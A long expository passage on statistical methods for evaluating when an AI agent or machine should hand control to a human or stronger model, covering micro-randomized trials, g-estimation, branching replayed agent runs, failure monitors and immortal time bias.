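Assigning whole runs to one rule or another lets researchers compare finished rules. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes BariFit, a trial of an app for people who had had weight-loss surgery, which randomised both whole runs and moments within them. The researchers randomised once, at the start, whether each participant would have occasional days without a step goal throughout the 120 days, because they wanted to compare two finished strategies. They randomised the activity suggestions repeatedly, because they wanted to learn when suggestions worked. A company with two finished switching rules can likewise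 assign whole conversations to one or the other, or whole shifts if staff adapt to the rule, and compare the averages. This comparison needs no model of the effects of individual steps in a run, but each additional rule needs its own runs.

These trials also show that a draw can differ from what happens. The HeartSteps team had planned to send suggestions with probability 0.4, or about two a day. In pilot tests, participants missed about one suggestion a day because their phones were in a bag or coat pocket, so the team raised the probability to 0.6. A support desk has the same problem if the software draws "human" when nobody is free. Its log should record both the draw and who took over, because an analyst who compared only completed handovers would reintroduce the selection bias that the draw had removed.

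HeartSteps never sent a suggestion when the phone's sensors indicated that the participant might be driving. The trial therefore can't show how a suggestion would affect a driver, and Qian and colleagues point out that any rule designed from its data must also send nothing then.

The effect also depends on the trial's schedule. A prompt may work for people who get one every other day but do almost nothing for people who get four a day and have stopped looking at them. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) therefore interprets the sign of an estimate as indicating whether sending more or fewer prompts than the trial did would help in that context. Similarly, a benefit measured while staff take half of all decisions may not hold under a rule that calls on them once a week.

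Health trials usually measure a result soon after the random draw, such as steps taken in the next half hour. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) does the same. Such early measurements can miss later offsets, since somebody who walks after a prompt may walk less in the evening. Sawarni and colleagues instead use the result of the whole run, which includes any such offset but also noise from everything else that happens before the run ends.

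### Step effects while later choices stay random

The easiest effect to estimate is that of deferring to the human now while coin tosses still decide who controls the later steps, because every run in the log continues that way. In the two-step example, 75% of the runs that a human began would succeed, compared with 62.5% of those the machine began. The difference is the 12.5 percentage points found earlier.

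To reduce the noise, Sawarni and colleagues use *augmented inverse probability weighting* (AIPW), which applies the doubly robust correction to each decision separately:

1. Divide the runs into five groups, keeping all the decisions from a run together.
2. For each group, use the other four to fit a regression that predicts a run's result from the history and the current draw.
3. For each decision, predict the result with and without the intervention, and take the difference.
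4. Correct the difference using the actual result. If the intervention took place, add the prediction error divided by the probability of the intervention. If it didn't, subtract the error divided by the probability of no intervention.
5. Average the corrected differences over the decisions of interest, such as all proposed order cancellations.

Suppose the regression wrongly predicts 70% success after a human's first step and 65% after the machine's, a difference of 5 points. Runs that a human began do 5 points better than predicted. Dividing this error by 0.5 gives a correction of 10, which is added to the predicted difference to give an average score of 15. Runs that the machine began do 2.5 points worse than predicted, which adds 5 and makes their average score 10. The overall average is 12.5, which is the true difference.

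A run with eight decisions produces eight scores but only one result. Sawarni and colleagues therefore add up the scores within each run before calculating the standard error. Treating the eight scores as independent observations would usually make the confidence interval too narrow.

### Removing later effects first

A manager may instead want to know the effect of a handover if nobody takes over again, or how a particular rule would perform over whole runs. *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects in Micro-Randomized Trials* (2024) mentions the first as one option in health trials. When runs are long, few logged sequences will happen to have no later takeovers or to match the rule's choices throughout.

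Sawarni and colleagues handle this with a *structural nested mean model*, a formula that gives the step effect at each decision as a function of the history. They fit it by *g-estimation*. James Robins developed both methods, as well as the g-formula. Vansteelandt and Joffe (2014), in *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation*, describe g-estimation as removing the effects of later treatments to estimate those of earlier ones.

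The two-step example shows how it works. We want the effect of a human at step 1 if the machine takes step 2.

1. Start with step 2. At tangled points the human succeeds 65% of the time and the machine 10%, so the effect of a human is 0.55. At routine points the rates are 85% and 90%, so the effect is −0.05.
2. Remove these effects from the runs in which a human took step 2. Subtract 0.55 from the result if the point was tangled, and add 0.05 if it was routine. A tangled run that a human rescued now counts as 0.45, and one that failed anyway counts as −0.55. Leave the other runs alone.
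3. Compare the adjusted results by who took step 1. They average 0.70 for the human and 0.50 for the machine, so the effect is 0.20.

An adjusted result of −0.55 obviously doesn't describe what would have happened in that run. The adjustments are right only on average.

To evaluate a whole rule, we adjust each run's result for the choices that differed from the rule's. The best rule uses a human at step 1, and at step 2 only for tangles. We first correct for step 2 by adding 0.55 to tangled runs where the machine took that step and 0.05 to routine runs where the human did. The adjusted results average 0.8375 for runs a human began and 0.775 for the rest, so the effect of using a human at step 1 is 0.0625. Adding 0.0625 to every run the machine began brings the overall average to 0.8375, which is the rule's true value. This estimate uses every run, whereas weighting would use only the quarter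 that matched the rule.

With long histories, the analyst can't make a separate comparison for every situation, so they write the effect as a formula with a coefficient for each relevant feature. They then look for the coefficients that leave the adjusted result unrelated to the current draw among runs with the same history. Sawarni and colleagues adapt a version from *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation* (2020), which can use machine learning for the predictions that reduce noise. Errors in the formula bias the estimate, but errors in those predictions don't, because the draw probabilities are known.

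Suppose the analyst assumes that a human at step 2 helps equally at routine and tangled points. G-estimation then gives an effect of 0.175, which is the correct average over the log. It also gives the correct 0.125 for step 1 when later choices stay random. But it puts the value of the best rule at 70.6%, about 13 points too low, because the formula can't represent a rule that sends humans where they help most. The analyst couldn't have detected this error by checking the randomisation, which was perfect, or by comparing the effects with those from AIPW, which would also have been 0.175 and 0.125. Sawarni and colleagues point out more generally that agreement on effects when later choices are random doesn't show that the formula is right when those choices are made another way.

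### Reviewing an agent's tool calls

They tried the methods on AI agents that use software tools. The intervention was to have a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, rather than a person, review a proposed tool call.

One test used τ-bench Retail, a simulated shop in which a support agent looks up accounts and changes orders for simulated customers. Two small models, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, served as agents. Each attempted 228 tasks ten times, for 2,280 runs per model. Whenever the agent proposed a tool call, a coin toss decided whether the system executed it at once or sent it to a reviewer. The reviewer could read the conversation and the shop's policy but couldn't query the database. It could approve the call, replace it, or suggest a question for the customer.

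With later reviews still random, review helped GPT-5 nano both on lookups and on calls that changed records. The 95% intervals for individual tools were above zero for cancelling orders and changing items but included zero for changing payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect over all lookups was close to zero, but the effect for lookups of account details was positive.

The whole-rule estimates needed the structural model. For GPT-5 nano, the group evaluated nine rules, each requiring review of every call of one kind and no others. One covers only calculations, and another only the agent's proposals to transfer a customer to a human. They ran the agent 456 times under each rule and compared the gain over never reviewing with the model-based estimate from the 2,280 randomised runs. Both methods gave a positive gain for all nine rules. The direct estimate fell inside the model-based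 95% interval for eight of the nine, and the two methods' intervals overlapped for all nine.

This is a useful check because the direct runs don't depend on the model. One randomised log was used to evaluate all nine rules, whereas testing them directly took 4,104 runs. But the check could miss an error of a few percentage points in the model, because each direct estimate has a margin of error of about 6.5 points if about half of the runs succeed and the comparison group was also 456 runs. The rules were also easy for the model, which had a separate coefficient for each tool in each of four phases of the conversation. A rule that reacted to the customer's tone would be a harder test, since the model has no term for tone.

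The other test, ToolSandbox, simulates a phone with tools for tasks such as messages, contacts and reminders, and gives partial credit. Reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls for time and calculations raised its score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing calls to the tool that turns a date and time into a timestamp raised the score by an estimated 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). Both estimates assume that later reviews stay random.

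A company that reviewed only the timestamp calls might get much of the benefit for less money, but the larger figure needs confirming. The experiment covered 49 overlapping groups of calls, and we would expect two or three of their intervals to exclude zero even if review had no effect. The estimate for the timestamp tool is about 2.4 standard errors from zero, while a standard correction for 49 comparisons would require about 3.3. Estimates that stand out in a long list also tend to be too high. Sawarni and colleagues recommend testing promising tools in a new trial with the comparison fixed in advance.

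These figures don't estimate the value of deferring to a person, because the reviewer was a model. A model doesn't tire, has no queue and reviews just as well when the system rarely calls it, so the assumptions about interference and stable agents are much easier to satisfy. The model also returned control after a single call, whereas a person who takes over a conversation often keeps it. The scores don't include the cost of the review.

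### What a random choice costs

Tossing a coin at every point often selects the worse controller, which harms nobody in a simulated shop but can harm real customers. In the two-step example, it lowers the success rate from 83.75% under the best rule to 68.75%, or 150 fewer successes per 1,000 runs.

If a good rule is already in use, the software can follow it most of the time and depart from it at random, but this makes the estimates less precise. Vansteelandt and Joffe give a formula in which the variance of an estimated effect is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)] when p, the chance of treatment, is constant. The table applies this formula to the two-step example, assuming all results are equally variable.

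| Chance of following the best rule at each step | Successes lost per 1,000 runs | Runs needed for equal precision | Total successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 1,000 | 150 |
| 90% | 25 | 2,778 | 69 |
| 99% | 2.4 | 25,253 | 60 |

Moving from 50% to 90% more than halves the total loss, but going from 90% to 99% hardly reduces it further and takes nine times as many runs. Very small probabilities mostly spread the same harm over a longer period, which may still be worthwhile if it lets people stop the experiment early when something goes wrong.

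Small probabilities make it easier to estimate the effect of a handover that is not followed by another. If the software hands over with probability 5% at each of 20 points, 36% of runs contain no handover and 38% contain exactly one. The log therefore includes many runs with no further handover, and the weights for the later choices never exceed 2.7. With a probability of 50% at each point, only about one run in a million would contain no handover. Qian and colleagues suggest frequent decision points with low probabilities when nobody knows in advance which moments matter.

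Designers may also want different probabilities for different situations, such as a 50% chance of a handover at half of the points and a 1% chance at the other half, where a mistake would be serious. By Vansteelandt and Joffe's formulas, a weighted estimate of the average effect would then have nearly seven times the variance of a g-estimate that assumes one common effect. The g-estimate is more precise because it gives 96% of its weight to the points with a 50% chance, so if handovers work differently where mistakes are serious, it will provide little information about the difference.

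When one kind of wrong choice is unacceptable at any probability, a support desk can randomise in only one direction, keeping every takeover the old rule requires and adding random ones elsewhere. This takes more staff time but never withholds help that the old rule would have given. The resulting log can be used to evaluate rules that keep all the old takeovers, with or without extra ones, but not rules that drop any of them. In a car, the safe direction is less clear, because giving the wheel to an inattentive driver can itself cause a crash.

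### How wide to make the window

If software randomises only near a cutoff, the width of the window determines how much we learn and what it costs. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* calculates both for the case where scores are evenly spread, half of the cases get the treatment, and results follow a straight line in the score under each option. If a coin decides the middle share Δ of cases, the precision relative to a fixed cutoff is

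1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

while the benefit of sending the right cases to the human, as opposed to choosing them at random, falls by a fraction Δ². The 20%, 35% and 50% windows below are sizes that earlier researchers compared, according to *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021).

| Share of cases randomised | Precision relative to a fixed cutoff | Benefit of sorting lost |
|---|---|---|
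| 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 20% | 1.24 | 4% |
| 35% | 1.69 | 12% |
| 50% | 2.31 | 25% |
| 100% | 4.00 | 100% |

A precision of 2.31 means the fixed cutoff would need 2.31 times as many cases to be equally precise. Narrow windows have little downside, but we learn little more from them than from a cutoff.

In this model, giving cases above the cutoff an 87.5% chance of a human and cases below it a 12.5% chance yields exactly the same precision, with the same loss in performance, as tossing a coin over the middle half. Both controllers also appear at every score, so the analyst can check whether the lines are straight instead of assuming it. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* proves that an optimal design never needs more than two levels of this kind, provided the chance of treatment never falls as the score rises. The paper finds that such designs can do better than the usual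 window when the budget doesn't allow treating exactly half of the cases, as is normal where staff are scarce. These results are for single decisions, so they are only a rough guide within a run, where earlier draws change later scores.

When the target rule is known before data collection starts, the draws can be designed around it. *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) derives the data-collecting rule that minimises variance subject to a safety constraint. Its estimates are unbiased and have lower variance than those from running the target rule. *SaVeR* (2024) also looks for a low-variance rule, and defines safety as keeping the expected return during data collection close to that of a baseline rule. A limit on expected return still permits a rare disaster if ordinary runs make up for it. A desk whose agents can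 delete accounts or send large payments would therefore also need to exclude those actions from the draw, and would learn as little about them as HeartSteps did about drivers.

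## Can the missing outcome be produced by replaying the run?

Randomising the switch makes the human's decision points comparable to the machine's, but we still observe only one result at each point. When a task runs in software, we can often get the other result by *branching*, which means restoring a run to an earlier point and executing each alternative from there.

### Restoring a run and trying each alternative

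Zhang and colleagues branch the runs of AI agents as follows:

1. Let the agent attempt a task, and record every action and response.
2. Pick some decision points in the run.
3. Start the task again and repeat the recorded actions up to one of those points.
4. Compare the repeated run with the original at every step, and discard it if they differ.
5. Execute each alternative from there: let the agent continue, hand over, or quit.
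6. Score each ending, minus the costs of reaching it.

Step 4 makes sure all the alternatives start from the same situation. Without it, if a simulated shop has sold out of an item since the first attempt, the new branches would be attempts at a different task. But discarding mismatches can distort the sample. If long, messy runs are the hardest to repeat exactly, the points that remain will be easier than average.

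Branching needs no importance weights or assumption about why people took over, because both results come from the same point. It also removes some noise. Suppose the 1,000 tangled points from earlier, half recoverable and half nearly lost, came from a simulated support desk. Tossing a coin at each point estimated the true benefit of 0.20 with a standard error of about 0.03. Branching at every point would reduce the standard error to 0.018. This takes 2,000 continuations instead of 1,000, but using the same number to toss a coin at 2,000 points would still leave a standard error of 0.021.

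Each pair of branches measures a step effect, so we still have to choose what happens after the first step. The stand-in for the human might finish the task or return control after one action. If we only want the value of one new switching rule and can reset the environment, it's simpler to run that rule on many tasks from the start. But we can use the same branches, like a randomised log, to evaluate many candidate rules and to train a new one.

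We can't reset a customer who has read a clumsy reply or a patient who has received a drug, and we can't recreate the exact traffic on a road. Some software is also hard to reset, such as an agent that has sent real emails.

Branching also needs someone to take over in every branch. A person who handles the same conversation twice will remember it, so each repetition needs a new person, and a study may need thousands. Researchers therefore use software in place of people. Like those of the tool-call reviews, their results don't measure the value of handing over to a person.

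### Equal risk, unequal benefit

Zhang and colleagues used branching to test rules that intervene when the predicted risk of failure is high. They worked in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating food or cleaning a dish. The agents were two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A success scored 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0. A handover lowered the score by 0.05 and each step lowered it by 0.01.

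Suppose the agent would fail after five more steps, while a handover at the same point would succeed after ten. Continuing scores −1.05, handing over scores 0.85 and quitting scores 0. The *regret* of a choice is the best branch's score minus the score of that choice, so continuing has a regret of 1.90 and quitting has a regret of 0.85. At another point where the agent is equally likely to fail, the handover might fail too, and quitting would then be best.

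Where the predicted risk was above 0.7, handing over was the best choice at 46% of points and quitting at 48%. These two kinds of point were mixed together along the whole range, so no threshold could separate them. Calibrating the scores better doesn't help, because it changes their values but not the order in which they rank the points. A standard correction cut the calibration error of the agent's own confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but the regret stayed at 0.318.

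The group then changed only what the monitor learned to predict. Every version used the same 26 facts about the run so far and the same kind of statistical model. All the single scores also used the same method to choose thresholds. The main test had 26 repetitions with different models and random seeds. The second test used points spread more evenly through each run.

| What the monitor learned to predict | Regret, main test | Regret, second test |
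|---|---|---|
| Failure if the agent continues | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Score if the agent continues | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Success if it hands over | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Gain from handing over | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Score if it hands over | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Both scores, predicted separately | 0.069 | 0.095 |

Training on the results of handovers instead of failures cut regret from 0.513 to 0.094, a reduction of 0.419 (95% interval 0.340 to 0.501). Predicting a handover's score worked better than predicting the gain from it. The gain is the step effect, but a gain near zero can mean either that both agents would succeed or that both would fail, and quitting is better only in the second case.

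The handovers in these tests went to an *oracle expert*, a planner built into the simulation. It keeps control until it solves the task or the run reaches its 20-step limit. It fails only if it finds no workable plan or runs out of steps, so its success depends almost entirely on whether the task is still recoverable. A person's success would also depend on things the monitor can't detect, such as whether they were paying attention.

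The group tested how much the planner's quality mattered by making it worse. Training on handover results still beat training on failures when the planner took a random action up to 40% of the time. But when the planner stopped after two or three steps, the single scores based on handovers did worse on average than the failure score, and only predicting both scores separately still helped.

### A handover to a stronger model

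In the next test, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, replaced the planner and kept control until the end of the run. The group first trained the controllers on branches that used GPT-5.4, then ran them on 300 new tasks. After each step, each controller could continue, hand over or quit.

| Rule | Handed over | Quit | Succeeded | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 0% | 0% | 24% | −0.719 |
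| Always hand over | 100% | 0% | 40% | −0.391 |
| Hand over on predicted failure | 48% | 27% | 37% | −0.146 |
| Trained on branch results | 35% | 28% | 45% | 0.020 |
| Quit at the first decision | 0% | 100% | 0% | −0.010 |

The controller trained on branches succeeded more often than the failure-based rule and handed over less often. Its average score was 0.166 higher, and it was ahead in all six repetitions. Almost all of the gain came from more successes and fewer failures. Making fewer handovers contributed less than 0.01, because each one lowered the score by only 0.05. Fewer handovers would matter more if each one took expensive staff time.

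The best controller scored only 0.030 more than quitting at the first decision, and the group gives no interval for that difference. A failure lowered the score by as much as a success raised it, so doing well depended heavily on knowing when to quit. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better handovers and how much from better quitting. Unlike the earlier comparison, it also doesn't isolate the effect of the training target, because the two controllers also differed in how they used the information about the run.

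### When predicting failure is enough

Zhang and colleagues found smaller gains elsewhere. The table compares the failure-based rule with a controller that uses all the recorded features and learns from branches.

| Benchmark | What the intervention did | Regret, failure-based | Regret, trained on branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Planner finished the task | 0.506 | 0.110 |
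| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | Took three steps from a known solution | 0.245 | 0.169 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Same model answered again with a calculation tool | 0.423 | 0.394 |
| HotpotQA (factual questions) | Same model answered again after a search | 0.436 | 0.417 |

For HotpotQA, the interval for the improvement includes zero. On the last two benchmarks, the intervention was only a second attempt by the same model, so there was often little to gain from choosing the right moment. When the group replaced the second attempt with the correct answer, the controller's advantage over the failure-based rule rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotpotQA.

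That last test also shows when a failure score is enough to decide whether to intervene. On these benchmarks, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −0.5, and intervening subtracts 0.1. An intervention that always succeeds therefore scores 0.9. If the agent fails with probability p, continuing scores 1 − 1.5p on average. Intervening is better whenever 1 − 1.5p < 0.9, or p > 1/15, so p alone is enough to decide. It would also be enough with any human who is equally likely to succeed in every case, but at most support desks the human's chance of success varies, because only some customers can still be won back.

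### Accurate alarms that make things worse

An intervention can also ruin a run that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) ran agents on the same tasks with and without a critic, a small language model that checks for signs of failure. When the critic raised an alarm, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions.

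Let p be the share of tasks that fail without the critic, r the share of those failures that the critic's interventions rescue, and d the share of successes that they ruin. Then

change in success rate = p · r − (1 − p) · d

and intervening helps only if p > d / (r + d). Worlds A and B earlier, which no ordinary log could tell apart, differed only in these rates (r = 0.6 and d = 0 in A, r = 1 and d = 0.4 in B). Running each task both ways would tell them apart, provided that nothing except the intervention differs.

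The critic was very good at predicting failure. Given a failing and a successful example picked at random, it would rate the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. Yet on 100 questions from HotpotQA, its interventions cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38%. For another, GLM-4.7, the best version made no difference. Qwen-3-8B fell from 57% to 51% when the critic intervened at its original threshold, and to 49% when interventions came at random at the same rate. Most of the harm therefore seems to have come from interrupting at all, and very little from bad timing. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer.

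With retries, even perfect predictions would have raised success by only 4 to 8 percentage points on these questions. A person who takes over and finishes the task may succeed on far more of the runs that would otherwise fail, so these figures are weak evidence about human handovers.

The group recommends estimating p, r and d in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. In their 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, the agent failed 89% of the time, and the interventions rescued 12% of failures and ruined 56% of successes. The failure rate was above the threshold of 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) = 82%, and the formula predicted a gain of 4 to 5 points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best version gained 2.8 points. The prediction had the right sign, but a pilot this small gives a very rough estimate, because only about five of the 50 tasks succeeded unaided in each pass and one more ruined success would change d by about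 20 points.

A fair comparison should also give every option the same number of attempts. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, recommends this, as well as judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure. An agent that succeeds half the time will succeed at least once in two independent attempts 75% of the time. If we compare a single machine attempt with a machine attempt followed by a human attempt, we may credit the human with the benefit of a second try. In the tests by Vasudev and colleagues, running Qwen-3-8B twice and always picking the better result would have raised its success rate to 68%, compared with 65% for interventions guided by perfect predictions.

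### Reruns that change on their own

Branching shows the effect of an intervention only if replaying the run without the intervention would lead to the original outcome. With language models, it often doesn't. Even when a model is set to always pick the most likely next word, small differences in how servers process requests can change the answer.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured how much this matters. They took 1,864 runs by two agents on three benchmarks and restarted them after every step except the last. At each point they tried four kinds of help:

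- The agent reflected on its progress.
- A critic checked the work and suggested a correction.
- A stronger model chose the next action.
- An adviser gave guidance based on past failures.

The agent then continued to the end each time, producing about 82,000 continuations in total. None of these is a full handover, although letting a stronger model choose one action comes close.

The group also restarted runs at the same points without giving any help. On ALFWorld, their best method for deciding afterwards which runs to restart, and where, raised the success rate of one agent, Gemma-4-31B, from 74.5% to 85.2%. Subtracting the effect of restarting alone reduced the gain from 10.7 points to 5.0. A restart without help can look useful because a failed run can only stay failed or improve, so a method that restarts mostly runs likely to fail will pick up some lucky successes. Anyone who branches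 from failed runs, hands them to a human and counts the successes will credit the human with lucky successes too, unless they also let the machine try again from the same point.

Successful runs have the opposite problem, because help can only make them worse. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated phone apps, helping at a random step of a successful run lowered the average score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for the other agent, Qwen3.6-35B. Li and colleagues therefore limited how often their method could interfere with successful runs, using the training runs to choose a limit between 5% and 30%. The method improved on leaving the agents alone in all 12 settings tested, by 7.8 points on average before subtracting the effect of restarting.

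They also found that the signals that best predict failure aren't the ones that best show where help would work. They ranked 14 measures of the agent's uncertainty by how well each did these two things, and the correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen. The model's estimate of how likely its own action was to be correct was among the worst predictors of Gemma's failures but the most consistent guide to where help worked. Finding the agent's first mistake isn't enough to show when to help either, because in runs that help could have rescued, the first error usually came in the last third, but the best time to help was around the middle.

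These results support Zhang and colleagues' finding about what monitors should learn, but suggest that the benefit can be much smaller. When the method made its decisions after Gemma's AppWorld runs had finished, training on failures gave a success rate of 69.3%, barely above the agent's unaided 69.0%, while training on the measured effects of help gave 73.4%. When it made them during the runs, the rates were 72.5% and 73.6% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

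### When the best action keeps changing

One pair of branches shows only one possible outcome of each choice. At a recoverable point in the support example, staff would succeed 80% of the time and the machine 50%. If we branch once, with independent luck in each branch, there is a 40% chance that only the staff succeed, a 10% chance that only the machine succeeds, and a 50% chance that both succeed or both fail. A single pair is therefore a poor guide to what to do at that point, even though the average over many points is accurate.

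In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found that such noise can be severe. They branched runs at 1,036 decision points in ToolSandbox, the simulated phone that Sawarni and colleagues also used. At each point, the agent could ask the user a question, look something up, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one, if that action was allowed there. It took the chosen kind of action for one turn, then carried on as usual. Across three rounds of the whole process, the best action changed at 345 of the 725 points that all three shared.

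Zhang and colleagues got much more stable results. When they repeated the branches five times at 72 ALFWorld points, the best action changed at only three of them. One likely reason is that their handovers lasted until the end of the run and often turned a failure into a success, whereas the agents in ToolSandbox could undo or repeat whatever happened in a single turn.

Liu and colleagues give an example in which one action scores 0.9 more than another 11% of the time and 0.1 less the other 89%. The first action is better on average, by 0.01, but a single pair of branches will make it look worse 89% of the time. We would need nearly 4,000 pairs for the average difference to be twice its standard error. Running that many would hardly be worthwhile at a single point, since choosing the wrong action lowers the average score by only 0.01. Repeating the branches matters more if a rare rescue is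 worth much more, as it might be when a human prevents a large wrong payment.

The averages in ToolSandbox were more stable than the individual labels. The group's controller beat the best fixed action by 0.009, 0.010 and 0.013 in the three rounds. But it had no advantage on unseen types of task when choosing between recorded branches.

The same study shows how a rule built from one-step branches can fail over a whole run. The labels measured the effect of overriding the agent once. When the controller could override the agent throughout the run, it did so at 93% of decision points, and the overall score fell by 0.071. The researchers then made the controller return control permanently after it proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. Overrides fell to 23%, and the score was 0.034 higher than with the agent alone, although the interval that accounts for differences between task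 types includes zero.

A scoring error can make handing over to a human look like the best action at every decision. Liu and colleagues also tried τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and stopped each branch after a fixed number of turns to save time. The benchmark gives zero to any conversation that doesn't end naturally. Transferring the customer to a human ended the conversation immediately, so it was the only action that could score above zero, and the controller chose it at all 6,771 test decisions. The group recognised the error and drew no conclusion about the controller. Letting every branch run to its natural end would have avoided the problem.

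### Asking experts what would have happened

If the task can't be reset, an expert can predict the missing outcome. For example, a doctor might estimate from a patient's record how the patient would have done on a different drug. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) proposes this as an intermediate step between using old records and trying a new policy on patients, which could be unsafe.

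Adding such predictions to the log as extra cases gives the wrong answer even if every prediction is correct. Suppose a log has two customers, both handled by the machine. The first had an easy problem that either agent would solve, and the second had one that neither could, so any switching rule would succeed half the time. An expert correctly predicts that a human would also have solved the first problem. If we add this prediction as a third case, two of the three cases now involve the easy problem. Reweighting this log to evaluate a rule that gives easy problems to a human and the rest to the machine then yields a success rate of 2/3 instead of 1/2.

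Tang and Wiens correct this by splitting each case's weight between the recorded result and the predicted one, so that annotated cases don't count more than others. When experts annotate every step and the weight is split equally, the estimate takes a simple form. In the notation used here, we start at the end of the run and work back using

Gₜ = π(dₜ | hₜ) · (rₜ + Gₜ₊₁) + π(d′ₜ | hₜ) · gₜ

where dₜ is the controller who took step t, d′ₜ is the other one and rₜ is the recorded result at that step. The expert's prediction, gₜ, is for the rest of the run if d′ₜ had taken this step and the target rule had governed every later one.

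The formula doesn't divide by switching probabilities, so the weights can't become enormous. But the estimate may depend heavily on the expert. If the target rule makes a fixed choice at each step, we use the recorded results until the log first departs from the rule, then replace the rest of the run with the expert's prediction. In the earlier example with 20 coin tosses, half of the runs depart at the first step, so the estimate for those runs is only the expert's guess about the whole conversation.

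Tang and Wiens tested the method on simulated sepsis patients, using 50 datasets of 1,000 patients each. The outcomes ranged from −1 to 1.

| Predictions used | Typical error in a policy's value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.113 |
| Perfect, added as extra cases | 0.128 |
| Perfect, with weights split | 0.013 |
| Predictions assume the old policy continues | 0.070 |
| The same, after a correction | 0.028 |

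The fourth row is more realistic than the third, because doctors know how patients fare under current practice and would struggle to imagine a long series of unfamiliar decisions. Random errors in the predictions had little effect because they mostly averaged out. However, the simulation generated all of these predictions, not doctors, so the results show that the formula works but not that people can make the predictions it requires.

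When we evaluate switching rules, the experts making the predictions may be the same people whose help we are trying to value. If staff overestimate their own success rate by 10 percentage points, collecting more predictions won't remove the error. In the first support log, the machine handled 760 of 1,000 points, so the estimate for all-human control would be 7.6 percentage points too high. We can check for this optimism by asking staff to predict the results of conversations their colleagues handled, without showing them the endings. The check is only partial because colleagues may have chosen to take over the conversations they expected to save.

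### Simulating the road after a takeover

When a safety driver takes the wheel of a self-driving car, the missing result is what the car would have done by itself. This is easier in one respect than the examples above, because engineers can rerun the car's software and don't need a stand-in for the human. They rebuild the scene from the car's sensor records, remove the takeover, and let the software keep driving in simulation to see whether it hits anything.

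Waymo, the robotaxi company, used this method in a 2020 safety paper on more than 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix. The company counted 47 collisions and minor contacts, of which 18 happened on the road. The other 29 occurred only in simulation, after engineers removed a safety driver's takeover. Counting only the real ones would have credited the software with avoiding contacts that safety drivers may have prevented.

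The simulated contacts depend on assumptions about everybody else on the road. If a safety driver brakes for a cyclist who is pulling out, the recording shows only what the cyclist did in front of a braking car. In the simulation the car may keep going, and the cyclist might stop, swerve or fail to notice. Repeating the cyclist's recorded movements may produce a collision that a real cyclist would have avoided, while assuming that the cyclist always reacts quickly will make the takeover look unnecessary. A learned world model would have the same difficulty, since it has few examples of what people do when a car fails to brake.

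The error can favour either the human or the machine. Suppose that replaying 100 takeovers with the software left in control produces 30 contacts if other road users never react and 10 if they react as well as an alert person can. The takeovers then prevented between 10 and 30 contacts, minus the real contacts that followed them, because a driver who swerves to avoid a cyclist may hit a parked car that the software would have missed. Reporting that range would be more honest than reporting a single number from one model of human reactions.

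## Which errors make deferral look better than it is?

If the cyclists in a simulation never brake, the analyst will count collisions that would never have happened as ones that safety drivers prevented. Even when nothing is simulated and control is assigned at random, takeovers can look more valuable than they are because the analyst grouped the runs badly or because people perform worse under the new switching rule than they did under the old one.

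### Runs that end before anyone can take over

Suppose 100 runs start under the machine's control, and 20 of them fail before anyone can take over. Staff then take over 40 of the other 80, picked at random. The takeovers make no difference, because 75% of the 80 succeed whoever is in control.

| | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff took over | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Staff never took over | 60 | 30 | 50% |

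Deferral appears to raise the success rate by 25 points. A run counts as a human one only if it lasts until the takeover, so all 20 early failures end up in the machine's row. Epidemiologists call this *immortal time bias* because patients in the treated group by definition can't have died before their treatment began. Researchers identified it in the 1970s, according to *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, and it still turns up regularly.

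The bias can be just as large when failures are spread over the whole run. Suppose a machine has a 5% chance of failing at each of 20 steps, so 36% of runs succeed. Software picks half of the runs for a human takeover at a random step, and the takeovers again have no effect. Some of the picked runs fail before the chosen step and are logged as machine failures. The runs that humans take over succeed 56% of the time, and the rest succeed 26% of the time.

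Errors of this size occur in published medical research. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes a Canadian study of 22,620 patients who had left hospital after treatment for chronic lung disease. The study counted patients as users of inhaled steroids if they filled a prescription within 90 days, so they had to survive long enough to fill it. Users appeared to have a 29% lower death rate. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a reanalysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. With immortal time in the analysis, the rate of bad outcomes with treatment was 0.56 times the rate without treatment. Once the researchers lined up the starting points, the ratio was 1.12 (95% interval 0.96 to 1.28), which was compatible with the result of a randomised trial.

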